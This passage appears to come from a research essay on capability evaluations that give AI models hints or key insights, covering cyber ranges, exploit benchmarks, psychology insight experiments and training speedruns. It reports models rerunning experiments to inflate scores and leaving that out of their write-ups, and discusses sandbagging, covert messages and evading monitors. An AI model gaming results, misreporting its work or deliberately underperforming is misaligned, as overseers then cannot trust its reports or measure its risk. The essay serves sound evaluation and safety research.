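A more basic limit of the method is that an expert can choose only from ideas the model has produced. It would have worked for Opus on the CIFAR speedrun, since an expert could have picked the shrunken pictures from Opus's list of ideas. But if an idea appears in one option out of 10,000, a list of 16 options will contain it only about 0.16% of the time, and when it is missing the expert can't supply it, even though they may know the model needs it.

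### A count of good options, and the golden solution's probability

To avoid the penalty on easy steps, the researchers who checked the expert method proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio. The expert counts how many of the N options make progress, then continues from the best one. If cⱼ options make progress at step j, the estimate is roughly

P(success) ≈ (c₁/N) × (c₂/N) × …

A trivial step now barely lowers the estimate, because nearly all the options are good. On the doubling task, this method gave 98%, close to the measured 96%.

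The estimate depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the options the expert does not count would never have led to success. A capable model may notice a bad step and correct it, so this assumption tends to make the estimate too low. The second is that all the good options are equally likely to lead to success. The expert continues only from the best one, so this assumption tends to make the estimate too high.

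In practice, the first error seems to have been larger. With three guided runs per task and ten options per step, the estimate was below the measured rate for final answers on eight of the ten tasks. On the freon task, the estimate was 24% and the measured rate was 91%. The researchers still preferred the new method to expert bits, but advised using only end-to-end runs for critical decisions. They tested the method mostly on tasks that the models often solved, so its accuracy when success is rare is unknown.

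Phuong and colleagues had one last method for tasks on which all the others failed. They took the golden solution and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that text:

P(success) ≈ P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) × …

Here each x is one token of the solution, which includes the written reasoning. The model's input also includes the instructions and any tool output up to that point.

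This gives a number for any task, but the number is usually too small to be useful. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole solution is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. The model might still solve the task most of the time in its own words. The result is only a lower limit on the success rate, so a very low result is not evidence of safety.

A sharp drop in probability at one point in the person's solution could mark an idea that the model would not have had, but it could equally mark an unusual choice of words. Evaluators could check by adding the idea to the instructions and running the model again, which amounts to giving it a written hint.

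### Hints in OpenAI's simulated networks

OpenAI has used written hints in its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, describes two of them. One imitated the network of a small online shop, and the other was a simpler exercise with two computers. Each model attempted them under three conditions:

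- "Normal", with the goal and the login key for the first computer
- "With Hints", which added a rough plan for reaching the goal
- "With Solver Code", which added part of a program that solves the task.

OpenAI ran 30 trials per condition on the shop and 16 on the simpler network. No model solved either one unaided or with hints. When given the partial code, o3 and o4-mini solved both with fairly high accuracy. The older o1 and o3-mini solved only the simpler network, and on the shop they did not always read the code properly, which is the kind of problem a full-solution control reveals.

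The hints were more like plans than insights. They listed the parts of the network that mattered and the rough order in which to deal with them, and every step of the intended attack was already familiar to security experts. With the hints, o3 and o4-mini got much further into the shop's network, but they got stuck when they needed to run their own commands on its web server, and only got past that point when they were given the code.

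That leaves a wide gap between two of the conditions. The models may have failed to find a way into the server, or they may have found one but failed to write working code. An intermediate condition that described the server's weakness in a sentence but gave no code would have helped separate the two explanations.

In July 2025 OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent under the same three conditions and got much the same results. It also tracked milestones, but warned that some important ones were too hard to measure. Milestones can therefore miss progress, and they can also overstate it. ChatGPT agent, for example, found the web server's user name more often than other models did, but probably by guessing it rather than by breaking into the machine where it was stored.

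In the GPT-5 tests of August 2025, OpenAI kept the hints but dropped the solver code because it made the task too easy. The smaller version of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking-mini, became the first model to solve the online shop with hints. It did better than the larger version, and OpenAI attributed this to the larger version usually working for less time. So a hint may help a weaker model that works for longer more than a stronger one that stops sooner.

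OpenAI reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts for unaided runs, but the success rate of a single attempt for hinted runs, so the two scores can't be compared directly. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts in both conditions would score 72% without hints and 10% with them. Measuring the effect of the hints requires single-attempt rates for both conditions.

By November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could solve the online shop without hints, as OpenAI reported. The help that the best model needed on this one task had fallen quickly:

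| Report | Model | Least help with which it solved the shop |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Partial code |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Partial code |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A rough plan |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | None |

This is some of the best evidence that hint levels can give early warning. The runs with hints showed progress in August, while a pass-or-fail test without hints would have shown none until November. But the evidence comes from only one task, which needed no new idea, and the warning was only about three months.

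### Tests that start from a known flaw

The cyber range sections of the November and December 2025 reports describe no hinted runs. Hints add little on tasks that a model can already solve, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) says that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex all failed the Medium Command and Control range. Hinted runs could have shown whether these models lacked a plan or the skill to carry one out.

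The pass/fail results in these reports are also unstable, because one success in 16 trials counts as a pass. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials would pass about 56% of the time. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2-Codex failed two ranges that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed.

GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve another range, Leaked Token, and it used a route the designers had not intended. A milestone estimate based on the intended route would have missed this success, as the estimates in the ten-task experiment missed many others. A hint describing the intended route might have steered the model away from the one that worked.

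CVE-Bench, another test in the same reports, already has a hinted version. It asks models to break into copies of real web applications with known flaws. Its "zero-day" instructions give only the goal, while its "one-day" instructions also describe the flaw. Testing a model with both on the same applications would separate its ability to find a flaw from its ability to exploit one. In November and December, OpenAI used only the zero-day instructions, on 34 of the 40 challenges.

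The ExploitBench benchmark always supplies the missing knowledge, which makes it the clearest example of this approach in 2026. According to the security vendor Penligent, it starts from a known vulnerability and tests whether the model can turn it into a working exploit. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from tests that don't supply the insight. Its FrontierCyber challenges give the model a security goal involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no suggested route. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

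The two benchmarks use different targets, and the FrontierCyber ones may also be harder to exploit once the flaw is known, so the gap between 100% and 38% can't be read as the share of Astra's failures that come from not finding the flaw. A description of a single flaw is also usually more like a fact about where to look than a new idea.

A proper comparison would tell Astra the flaw in each of the 140 challenges it failed, but many of those challenges may have no known flaw.

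## What experiments found when solvers were given the insight

Decades before there were AI models to test, psychologists took puzzles that few people solve, told some people the key idea, and measured how many more of them succeeded. The idea barely helped on one famous puzzle. On another, nearly everyone who was told the idea succeeded, compared with a small minority of those who weren't.

### The nine-dot problem

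In the nine-dot problem, the solver has to draw four straight lines through all the dots in a three-by-three square, without lifting the pen or retracing a line. *Training for Insight* (Kershaw and Ohlsson, 2001) puts the success rate of college students given a few minutes at under 5%. The traditional explanation is that people see the dots as a square and keep their lines inside it. If so, the insight they need is that the lines can go outside the square.

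In *The nine-dot problem*, Burnham and Davis (1969) told people they could draw lines outside the square, gave them ten minutes, and found the instruction only marginally effective. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba gave the same instruction in 1981. Their participants drew lines outside the square but often still failed. According to Kershaw and Ohlsson, the instruction worked in these studies only when people also got a hint that gave away part of the solution. *Key Actions in Insight Problems* (Kershaw, 2004) reports that 62% solved the problem when Weisberg and Alba also gave them the first line.

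The first line is a quarter of the answer, so giving it to people completes part of the solution as well as giving them an idea. The line also helps people who don't get the instruction, though slowly. In another experiment that Kershaw describes, 6% of the people who got only the first line had succeeded after ten attempts, and 47% had succeeded after twenty.

Visual hints helped solvers no more than verbal hints did. In *When insight just won't come*, people saw shading in the shape of the solution, which hardly helped. Some also learned that the shading was relevant, but the further improvement was not statistically significant.

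Kershaw and Ohlsson think psychologists had picked the wrong insight. In their view, people are willing to draw outside the square but reluctant to turn where there is no dot. Kershaw later tested 120 people on the nine-dot problem and three variants that also required such a turn. Although 83% drew lines outside the dots, only 47% found the solution.

Knowing about the turns wasn't enough for most people either. Kershaw's participants had practised on similar puzzles, and the experimenter had told them they would have to turn in the empty space between dots. They also had the first of the solution's four lines. Of the 30 who then got the nine-dot problem, 40% solved it within four minutes, which is far better than under 5%.

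Every solution to the nine-dot problem goes outside the square, but lacking that idea isn't what stops most people. Someone writing hints for an AI model could learn that an idea is essential by checking whether the solution still works without it, but only a trial with real solvers shows whether lacking the idea is what stops them.

### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In a group that got no help, 8% thought of it.

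Other participants first read a story that contains the insight in a military setting. A general wants to capture a fortress, but all the roads to it have mines that a large force would set off. He splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together.

In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, and then worked on the radiation problem. Twelve were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and eleven of them solved the problem. The other fifteen were not told this, and only three solved it. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well.

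In another experiment, people got the hint after trying the problem without it. Before the hint, 43% had found the solution, and 76% had found it by the end.

| What people had | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| Three stories, no hint | 20% |
| One story, before the hint | 43% |
| One story, after the hint | 76% |
| Three stories and the hint | 92% |

The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but later work found the same pattern. In the summary by Pedone and colleagues (2001), about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% solved it with the story, and roughly another 50% solved it after the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that people must both notice the analogy and apply it to succeed before the hint, but only need to apply it afterwards.

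A second attempt also gives people more time, which could account for some of the gain. Gick and Holyoak checked this by taking ten people through the same stages with an irrelevant story. One solved the problem before reading the story, and none of the other nine solved it afterwards. An irrelevant hint is the same kind of control in a test of an AI model.

People learned from the hint only that something they already knew was relevant; it added no information about tumours or rays. So a solver can have an insight in memory and still behave like someone who has never heard of it. This matters for AI models that have been trained on most of the published literature.

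Knowing the idea helped much more here than in the nine-dot problem because a solver who realises that weak rays can converge only has to write that down, while one who knows the nine-dot lines can leave the square still has to work out where they go. Gick and Holyoak doubted that their result would extend to problems with many separate steps. They cited an earlier study of river-crossing puzzles, in which solving one version helped with another only when the experimenters explained how the two corresponded.

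In another of their experiments, 22 people came up with the general's solution themselves, and 41% of them went on to solve the radiation problem, compared with 76% of people who were given the solution. Those who had worked it out had usually written down two or three other ideas as well, and many of their versions were vague about the groups arriving together. For this problem at least, being given a clear statement of the idea helped more than having come up with it. This matters for interpreting hinted tests, because evaluators assume that a solver who is told an idea is in much the same position as one who found it.

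The story also narrowed the range of solutions people proposed. Without the story, 28% proposed making the healthy tissue less sensitive to the rays or otherwise protecting it, compared with 2% of those given the story. If one of those proposals had been the better answer, the story would have led people away from it.

### InnovationEval

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar comparison on AI models in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can rediscover a known insight that was absent from its training data. The insight was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

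GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the improvement with SDPO's.

Neither model found a method comparable to SDPO. By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure was only 15% when comparing scores after similar training times and counting only the changes that the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method produced no real improvement.

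Both models nevertheless reported inflated results, because they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. This makes a useless method look good by luck. If scores vary randomly in a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true mean. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores, but Owen and Bye consider it unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

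The models did not find the insight or a good substitute, but they might still have been able to use SDPO if they had known about it. Epoch looked at this possibility in two ways.

Before Epoch finished its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. Its account of the work never mentioned the method, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned the attempt after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the score in the original paper.

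Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Owen and Bye expected this to help even more than having memorised some of the details, but Fable 5 still fell short of the original score.

Only the comparison of Fable 5 with and without the paper isolates the effect of being told the insight, because the model and the task stay the same and only the supplied text changes. Astra and Sol differ in general ability as well as in what they know about SDPO, so Astra might have beaten Sol even if neither had heard of it. How much a model remembers is also uncertain, and as the radiation problem showed, a solver may not use what it remembers. Fable 5 gained practically nothing without the paper, so almost any improvement it made with the paper came from the paper.

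The comparison is not a clean test of an insight, because a research paper also contains settings, experimental details and evidence that the method works. But this extra help makes the shortfall more informative. If Fable 5 could not match SDPO with the whole paper, a sentence stating the idea would presumably not have been enough either.

Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them. That is a fair reading, but matching the published score is a demanding standard, because SDPO's inventors had presumably tuned it before publishing. A model that got most of the benefit would still have fallen short. For a dangerous capability, most of the benefit may be enough, or it may be worthless, as with an exploit that almost works. InnovationEval has also covered only one method so far, which may be unusually hard to reproduce.

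### Hints in the language-model speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) compared hinted and unaided runs on a much larger scale, but with models that are now old. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three.

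The benchmark has 19 tasks. In each one, an agent starts with the program behind one record and tries to match the next record. Its score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers:

share recovered = (starting time − agent's time) / (starting time − next record's time)

If people cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cuts it to nine, the agent recovers 50% of that improvement. An agent that changes nothing scores zero, and one that makes the program slower gets a negative score.

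Zhao and colleagues wrote three hints for each task: a plain-language description, a short imitation of a research paper, and pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps). They tried the hints singly and in combination on four models, with five ways of organising the agent's search and three repeats of each. The 6,840 runs took about ten hours each on average.

Without hints, no model recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table shows the average share recovered with each kind of hint, as a range over the five search methods.

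| Model | Description | Short paper | Pseudocode | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16–26% | 12–25% | 40–43% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6–10% | 9–20% | 7–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9–19% | 15–24% | 13–23% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3–14% | 6–34% | 5–18% | 10–31% |

Of the three, the description is the closest to stating an insight, and it didn't help any model much. Even o3-mini, the best of them, gained much more from the pseudocode. This suggests that o3-mini's main problem was turning an idea into a working program, since pseudocode is already partway to one.

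The averages may hide some tasks that do depend on one key insight. Some records came from a new algorithm and others from adjustments to suit the hardware. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a training method that came from original research and cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A sentence describing Muon might help a model far more than a sentence describing a hardware adjustment, and an average over 19 tasks would not show that difference.

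DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes in the hints and broke the program, whereas without a hint it often left the code nearly unchanged. R1 did much better with all three hints together than with any one of them. A single hint may have given R1 enough information to attempt the change but not enough to finish it. But for o3-mini, adding the description to the pseudocode lowered the score by 5 to 13 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suspect that o3-mini handled long instructions less well.

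Accurate documentation could also lower scores. The twelfth record relies on FlexAttention, a programming tool released in August 2024, possibly too late for R1 and o3-mini to have learned about it in training. Zhao and colleagues gave both models an explanation of the tool with examples of its use. R1's score on that record fell from 9% to 7%, and o3-mini's from 10% to 6%. The drops are small, but one would expect the scores to have risen if the models had lacked only the information.

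Execution errors also accumulated. In a separate experiment, o3-mini was given all three hints for every record but had to build on its own earlier programs. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speed-up. An agent that knows every idea in a long project may still fail, because each flawed step makes the next one harder.

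Newer models carry out this kind of work much better. In Prime Intellect's 2026 contest, which also involved training a small language model, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record with no hints, while the 2025 models had done poorly on similar work even with instructions. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 contest counted training steps instead of minutes and had one large gap to close instead of 19 smaller ones.

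A result from January 2026 fits this pattern. An AI method called TTT-Discover sped up a piece of code used in the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, beating the best human version by more than 15%. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the engineers who set the task found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

### Hacking with and without help

Hacking tests have also produced both small and large effects. In *Cybench* (2024), Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested agents on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. These tasks have long been too easy for newer models. Agents got only the goal in the unguided version, while the guided version led them towards it through a series of smaller questions.

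GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the 40 tasks unguided and 17.5% guided, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. Chance could easily explain both differences, which amount to two tasks and one task. The questions mostly supplied a plan, like the hints in OpenAI's simulated networks, and a plan did little to help models that could not carry out the steps.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given a public description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions. The other models they tested, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the descriptions.

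A description of a flaw is more a fact than an insight, but it has the same effect on an agent that can do everything else the task requires. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 received the same descriptions, but only GPT-4 had the skill to use them.

### Agents that had good ideas and dropped them

A model can also have a promising idea and abandon it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or looked them up.

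The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but quickly dismissed them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

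The agents also reviewed their own work and identified many of the problems that the human experts later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of trying something else.

The evidence covers only two cases. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for their scepticism about rapid self-improvement in AI. The team disagreed about what caused the failures. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had committed to an early view and could not make use of criticism.

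The agents' behaviour is still hard to divide neatly into finding an insight and executing it. An agent that lists a good idea and discards it hours later has in one sense found it, but it will fail just like an agent that never thought of it. Claude Opus 4.8 similarly listed shrunken pictures as a possible improvement in the CIFAR contest but didn't try them. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO even though it had probably read that SDPO works.

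Such an agent may need very little help. If it has listed five directions that seem equally promising, telling it which one to pursue takes about 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5) and adds no new idea. An evaluator could test this by restarting the agent with its own list and advising it to persist with one item. If it then succeeded, that would suggest its weakness was in judging ideas, and a user with reasonable judgement could make up for that without having to be inventive.

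### Large gains, small gains and harm

Gains were large when little work remained after the idea, as in the radiation problem, or when the solver could already do the remaining work, as when GPT-4 was given descriptions of known flaws. Gains were small when the solver could not do the remaining work, as with the descriptions in the speedrun, or when lacking the idea was not the real obstacle, as in the nine-dot problem. Hints hurt results when a model attempted something beyond its skill and did worse than if it had changed nothing. The harmful cases among AI models come mainly from older ones, but they make it harder to treat a hinted score as the best a model could do.

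As models improve, the effect of the same hint can change from one of these patterns to another. Suppose that no model can succeed without the insight. A weak model that could execute the idea 1% of the time gains at most one percentage point from the hint. A better model that finds the idea 1% of the time and executes it 60% of the time gains about 59 points. An even better model that finds the idea 90% of the time and executes it 95% of the time gains less than ten points.

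The rough plan for OpenAI's simulated online shop went through all three stages between April and November 2025, so an evaluator who had tried it only in April would have concluded that a plan did not help.

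## Whether failure with the insight in hand bounds the risk

If a model fails at a dangerous task even after evaluators tell it the insight, it would presumably also fail without being told. The insight can only have helped, so the score with the insight should be a ceiling on what the model can do alone.

Such a ceiling would be more useful than one based on unaided failures, because it would still apply once the model has the insight. After 100 failures in a row, the 3/n rule puts either ceiling at a success rate of about 3%. But the ceiling from unaided failures no longer applies once a user tells the model the idea, or once one lucky run finds it and the user passes it on to later runs.

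The argument needs five premises:

- The evaluators know the insight that matters.
- Being told the insight never makes the model do worse.
- Being told the insight is at least as good as discovering it.
- The model is trying.
- The test gives the model the time, tools and number of attempts that it would have in real use.

### Insights that the evaluators don't have

Evaluators can't supply an idea that nobody has had. They may also supply a correct idea when a different one would suit the model better. The standard inability argument set out in *Safety Cases* (2024) addresses this with the premise that the red team, the people who play the attacker, must be "sufficiently competitive with users and the AI systems" at identifying harmful strategies.

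For human attackers, evaluators can check this premise by comparing the red team's size and skill with the attackers'. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 analysis from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Clymer compares a red team of 100 full-time contractors with the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. The red team has more people, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

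The comparison is much harder when the attacker is the model. Clymer warns that a model's best strategies may be hard for people to guess, because models don't work the way people do. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Evaluators who based their hints on how the experts worked might steer the agents away from frequent checking, even though it suits them. Clymer's other example is hiding messages in ordinary text, which can be done in so many ways that testers may never think of the ones a model is good at.

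A recent experiment shows how far a supplied strategy can fall short of what a model can do. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had AI agents measure how a material sample conducts and stores heat. The agents designed heating experiments, fitted a simulator to the results, and gave a range they were 95% sure contained each property's true value. In the hardest tasks, the simulator left out some real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the sample.

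GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time on these tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 5.5's. Astra succeeded mainly by choosing experiments in which the faulty simulator was still accurate, such as heating the sample gently. When Weston and colleagues told Opus this strategy, it ran gentler experiments in nearly every attempt. Its score for accuracy and precision improved 2.5-fold, but its ranges contained the true value only four percentage points more often. The result was similar on a new set of tasks.

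With no hint and a higher reasoning setting, Opus's score improved 28-fold and its ranges contained the truth 97% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the hinted runs could easily have concluded that Opus couldn't do the task even when told how, and a limit based on those runs would have been badly wrong. At the maximum setting, where it did about as well, Opus ran a low-power experiment in only 18% of attempts, compared with Astra's 70%, and mostly worked out which of its existing data to trust. Because the reasoning setting changed as well as the hint, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the different approach.

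One reply is that a model still has to carry out an unknown insight, so if it has failed with each known insight in a field, a new one probably won't help. This is a good reply when every route ends in the same difficult work, such as the skilled laboratory work that any biological weapon requires. But the insights that save the most work are the most dangerous to miss. The reply is therefore weaker in computer security, where a new idea can remove most of the work, as converging rays did in the radiation problem.

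Evaluators can also look for missing ideas by asking several models to propose routes, or by searching the tested model's transcripts for ideas it mentioned and dropped. A checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that a safety case against hacking should include at least one threat that nobody is discussing in the literature. This is useful, but it only adds threats that someone on the team has thought of.

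### Hints that lower the score

An accurate hint can make a model perform worse, as happened with several models in the speedrun and in formal mathematics. If a hint cuts a model's success rate from 4% to 1%, the score with the hint understates what the model can do alone.

Longer hints don't reliably help more. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model more and more of a worked chain of reasoning for each problem. On 68% to 75% of the problems, the model succeeded with some amount of the reasoning but failed when it saw more.

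Text unrelated to the problem can do more harm. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) took mathematics problems that all 15 of its models solved every time, and inserted reasoning about a different problem into the models' own working. The average success rate fell from 100% to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, recovered only 33% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98% of the time. A hint in the instructions is less disruptive than unrelated text inserted into a model's reasoning. But a hint about one approach could still distract a model that would have done better with another, and a stronger model isn't necessarily less easily distracted.

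Evaluators can partly fix the problem by testing several forms of the hint and using the highest success rate. They might try one sentence, a paragraph, an outline and a worked example from another field, and also include runs with no hint. The highest rate then can't be lower than the unaided rate, because the unaided rate is among those compared.

This requires more runs. To limit the success rate with the best of five forms to 3%, evaluators need 100 failures with each form, or 500 in all. If they divided 100 runs among the five forms and all failed, the 20 failures with each would give a limit of about 14%. The fix is also incomplete, because an attacker may find a better wording than any the evaluators tried.

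### Being told and finding out

A model that discovers an insight may understand the target better than one that is only told it, so evaluators need to distinguish the success rate of runs that were told the insight from that of runs that found it. Suppose that a model happens to understand the target well in 1% of runs. In those runs, it always finds the insight and completes the attack 90% of the time. In the other 99%, it never finds the insight, and it completes the attack 2% of the time when told.

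| Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All runs, unaided | 0.9% |
| All runs, told the insight | 2.9% |
| Only the runs that found the insight | 90% |

The hinted rate of 2.9% is still a valid ceiling on the unaided rate of 0.9%. But multiplying it by the 1% discovery rate to refine the estimate gives 0.03%, which is about thirty times too low, because the runs in which the model finds the insight are the same ones in which it can use it.

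The ceiling also fails if a user can save a promising run. A user who notices that the model has found the insight can copy the whole transcript and restart from that point many times, with a 90% chance of success each time. The hinted runs didn't reveal this success rate because they gave the model the insight without the understanding it has when it finds the insight itself.

The milestone calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues has the same weakness. Its assumption about prepared starting points must hold for every history by which the model could actually reach a milestone, not just on average. Suppose a model grasps the target in 10% of runs and passes both of two milestones in those runs, but passes neither in the rest. If each milestone is tested separately from fresh starts, the model passes each one 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 1% for the whole task, when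 the true rate is 10%.

Some evidence suggests that models make poor use of reasoning they did not produce. Li and Goyal also gave ten models the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning, on problems that each model had solved at most once in eight tries. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were this hard for all ten. Models did no better when the reasoning came from the model that had supplied their training examples than when it came from others. These were small open models from 2025, and they may have failed because they could not do the remaining mathematics, rather than because the reasoning came from another model.

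Gick and Holyoak's study found the opposite: people who were given the general's solution did better than those who had worked it out. So being given an insight is not always better or worse than finding it. If a model sometimes finds the insight by itself, evaluators can compare the two directly. They would restart the model many times from just after the discovery, with its transcript intact, and compare its success rate with the rate when it starts from a written hint. GPT-5.2 had the key idea for Irregular's code-breaking puzzle early in its run, so restarting from that point would test almost all of the execution. But if a model finds an idea only once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators may never get a transcript to restart from.

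### Whether the model is trying

All of this assumes that the model is doing its best. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) identifies this as an assumption behind dangerous-capability evaluations generally. A sandbagging model could fail as easily with the insight as without it.

Supplying the insight makes one kind of sandbagging harder. Evaluators can bring out a hidden ability with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever works among the things a model tries. A model could resist by never trying the approach that would work, so that training has nothing to strengthen. Clymer proposes that people name a strategy, tell the model to try it and check that it does. The model then can't credibly pretend that the strategy never occurred to it.

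A model that is given the key strategy can still carry it out badly on purpose. Clymer suggests training a second model to check whether the first is executing the strategy as competently as expected, and alerting a person when the results are suspiciously poor. This works for familiar tasks, where people know what competent work looks like, but on a task that no human has done, a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one.

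Clymer lists two more reasons, neither strategic, why a model might not try its best. It may be averse to harmful tasks even after training meant to remove its refusals, or it may imitate what a person would do instead of doing the task as well as it can. Both should be easier to remove than deliberate sandbagging, because they will probably also appear in ordinary training, where developers can correct them. Developers would have few chances to notice a model that holds back only in the most important tests.

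Evaluators can check their elicitation methods by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether the methods recover it. Success is good evidence that the methods work, but the test covers only abilities the researchers already knew the model had.

### Time, tools and attempts

Opus 5.5's results depended heavily on test conditions. It wrote about 3,500 tokens per task at its default setting and about 47,000 at the higher setting that produced the 28-fold improvement. The cost rose from $0.14 to $1.54 per task, which would not deter any serious attacker. But Weston and colleagues found no detectable improvement in older and open-weight models at their highest reasoning settings, so evaluators can't correct for low effort with a standard multiplier and have to run the more expensive test at high effort.

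Limits set by the evaluators can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. At Opus's maximum setting, 33 of 198 runs reached a cap on the amount of text the model could read and ended without an answer. When the cap was doubled, 22 of those 33 runs produced an answer. On the hardest tasks, the share of true values inside the model's ranges rose from 93% to 99%.

Even under generous conditions, test tasks may not represent the real ones. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which covers the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, rates the test results as moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. A test that supplies the insight has the same weakness, because a model may fail to apply the idea to the one program the evaluators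 chose and still be able to apply it to an easier target.

Conditions also change after the test. Clymer therefore limits the analysis to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and recommends repeating the tests as tools and training methods improve. Retesting works only while the developer controls the model. If someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, other people can keep improving its tools, and nobody can withdraw it when a later test gives a worse result.

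### The bound and its largest term

Suppose that the evaluators have dealt with every premise except the one about knowing the insight. They can then put a number on what remains. Let u be the chance that an attempt takes an untested route, meaning one that depends on an insight the evaluators did not supply. Let q be the highest success rate the model could have on all other routes, which use either a tested insight or no insight. Then

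P(success) = u × P(success on an untested route) + (1 − u) × P(success on any other route)

The evaluators know nothing about success on untested routes, so they have to allow for a rate of 100%. On the other routes, the rate is at most q. Therefore

P(success) ≤ u + (1 − u)q

If 100 failures with the insight support a q of 3%, and u is 5%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.9%. Most of that comes from u, which the test did not measure.

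| u | q | Bound on success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 2.5% | 3% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 3% | 4.0% |

More testing of the same insight soon stops being useful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* gives an example safety threshold of 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting it takes about 4,600 failures in a row. van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single run of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 4,600 runs would cost about $14 million to $23 million. If u is 5%, those runs would lower the bound only from 7.9% to 5.1%.

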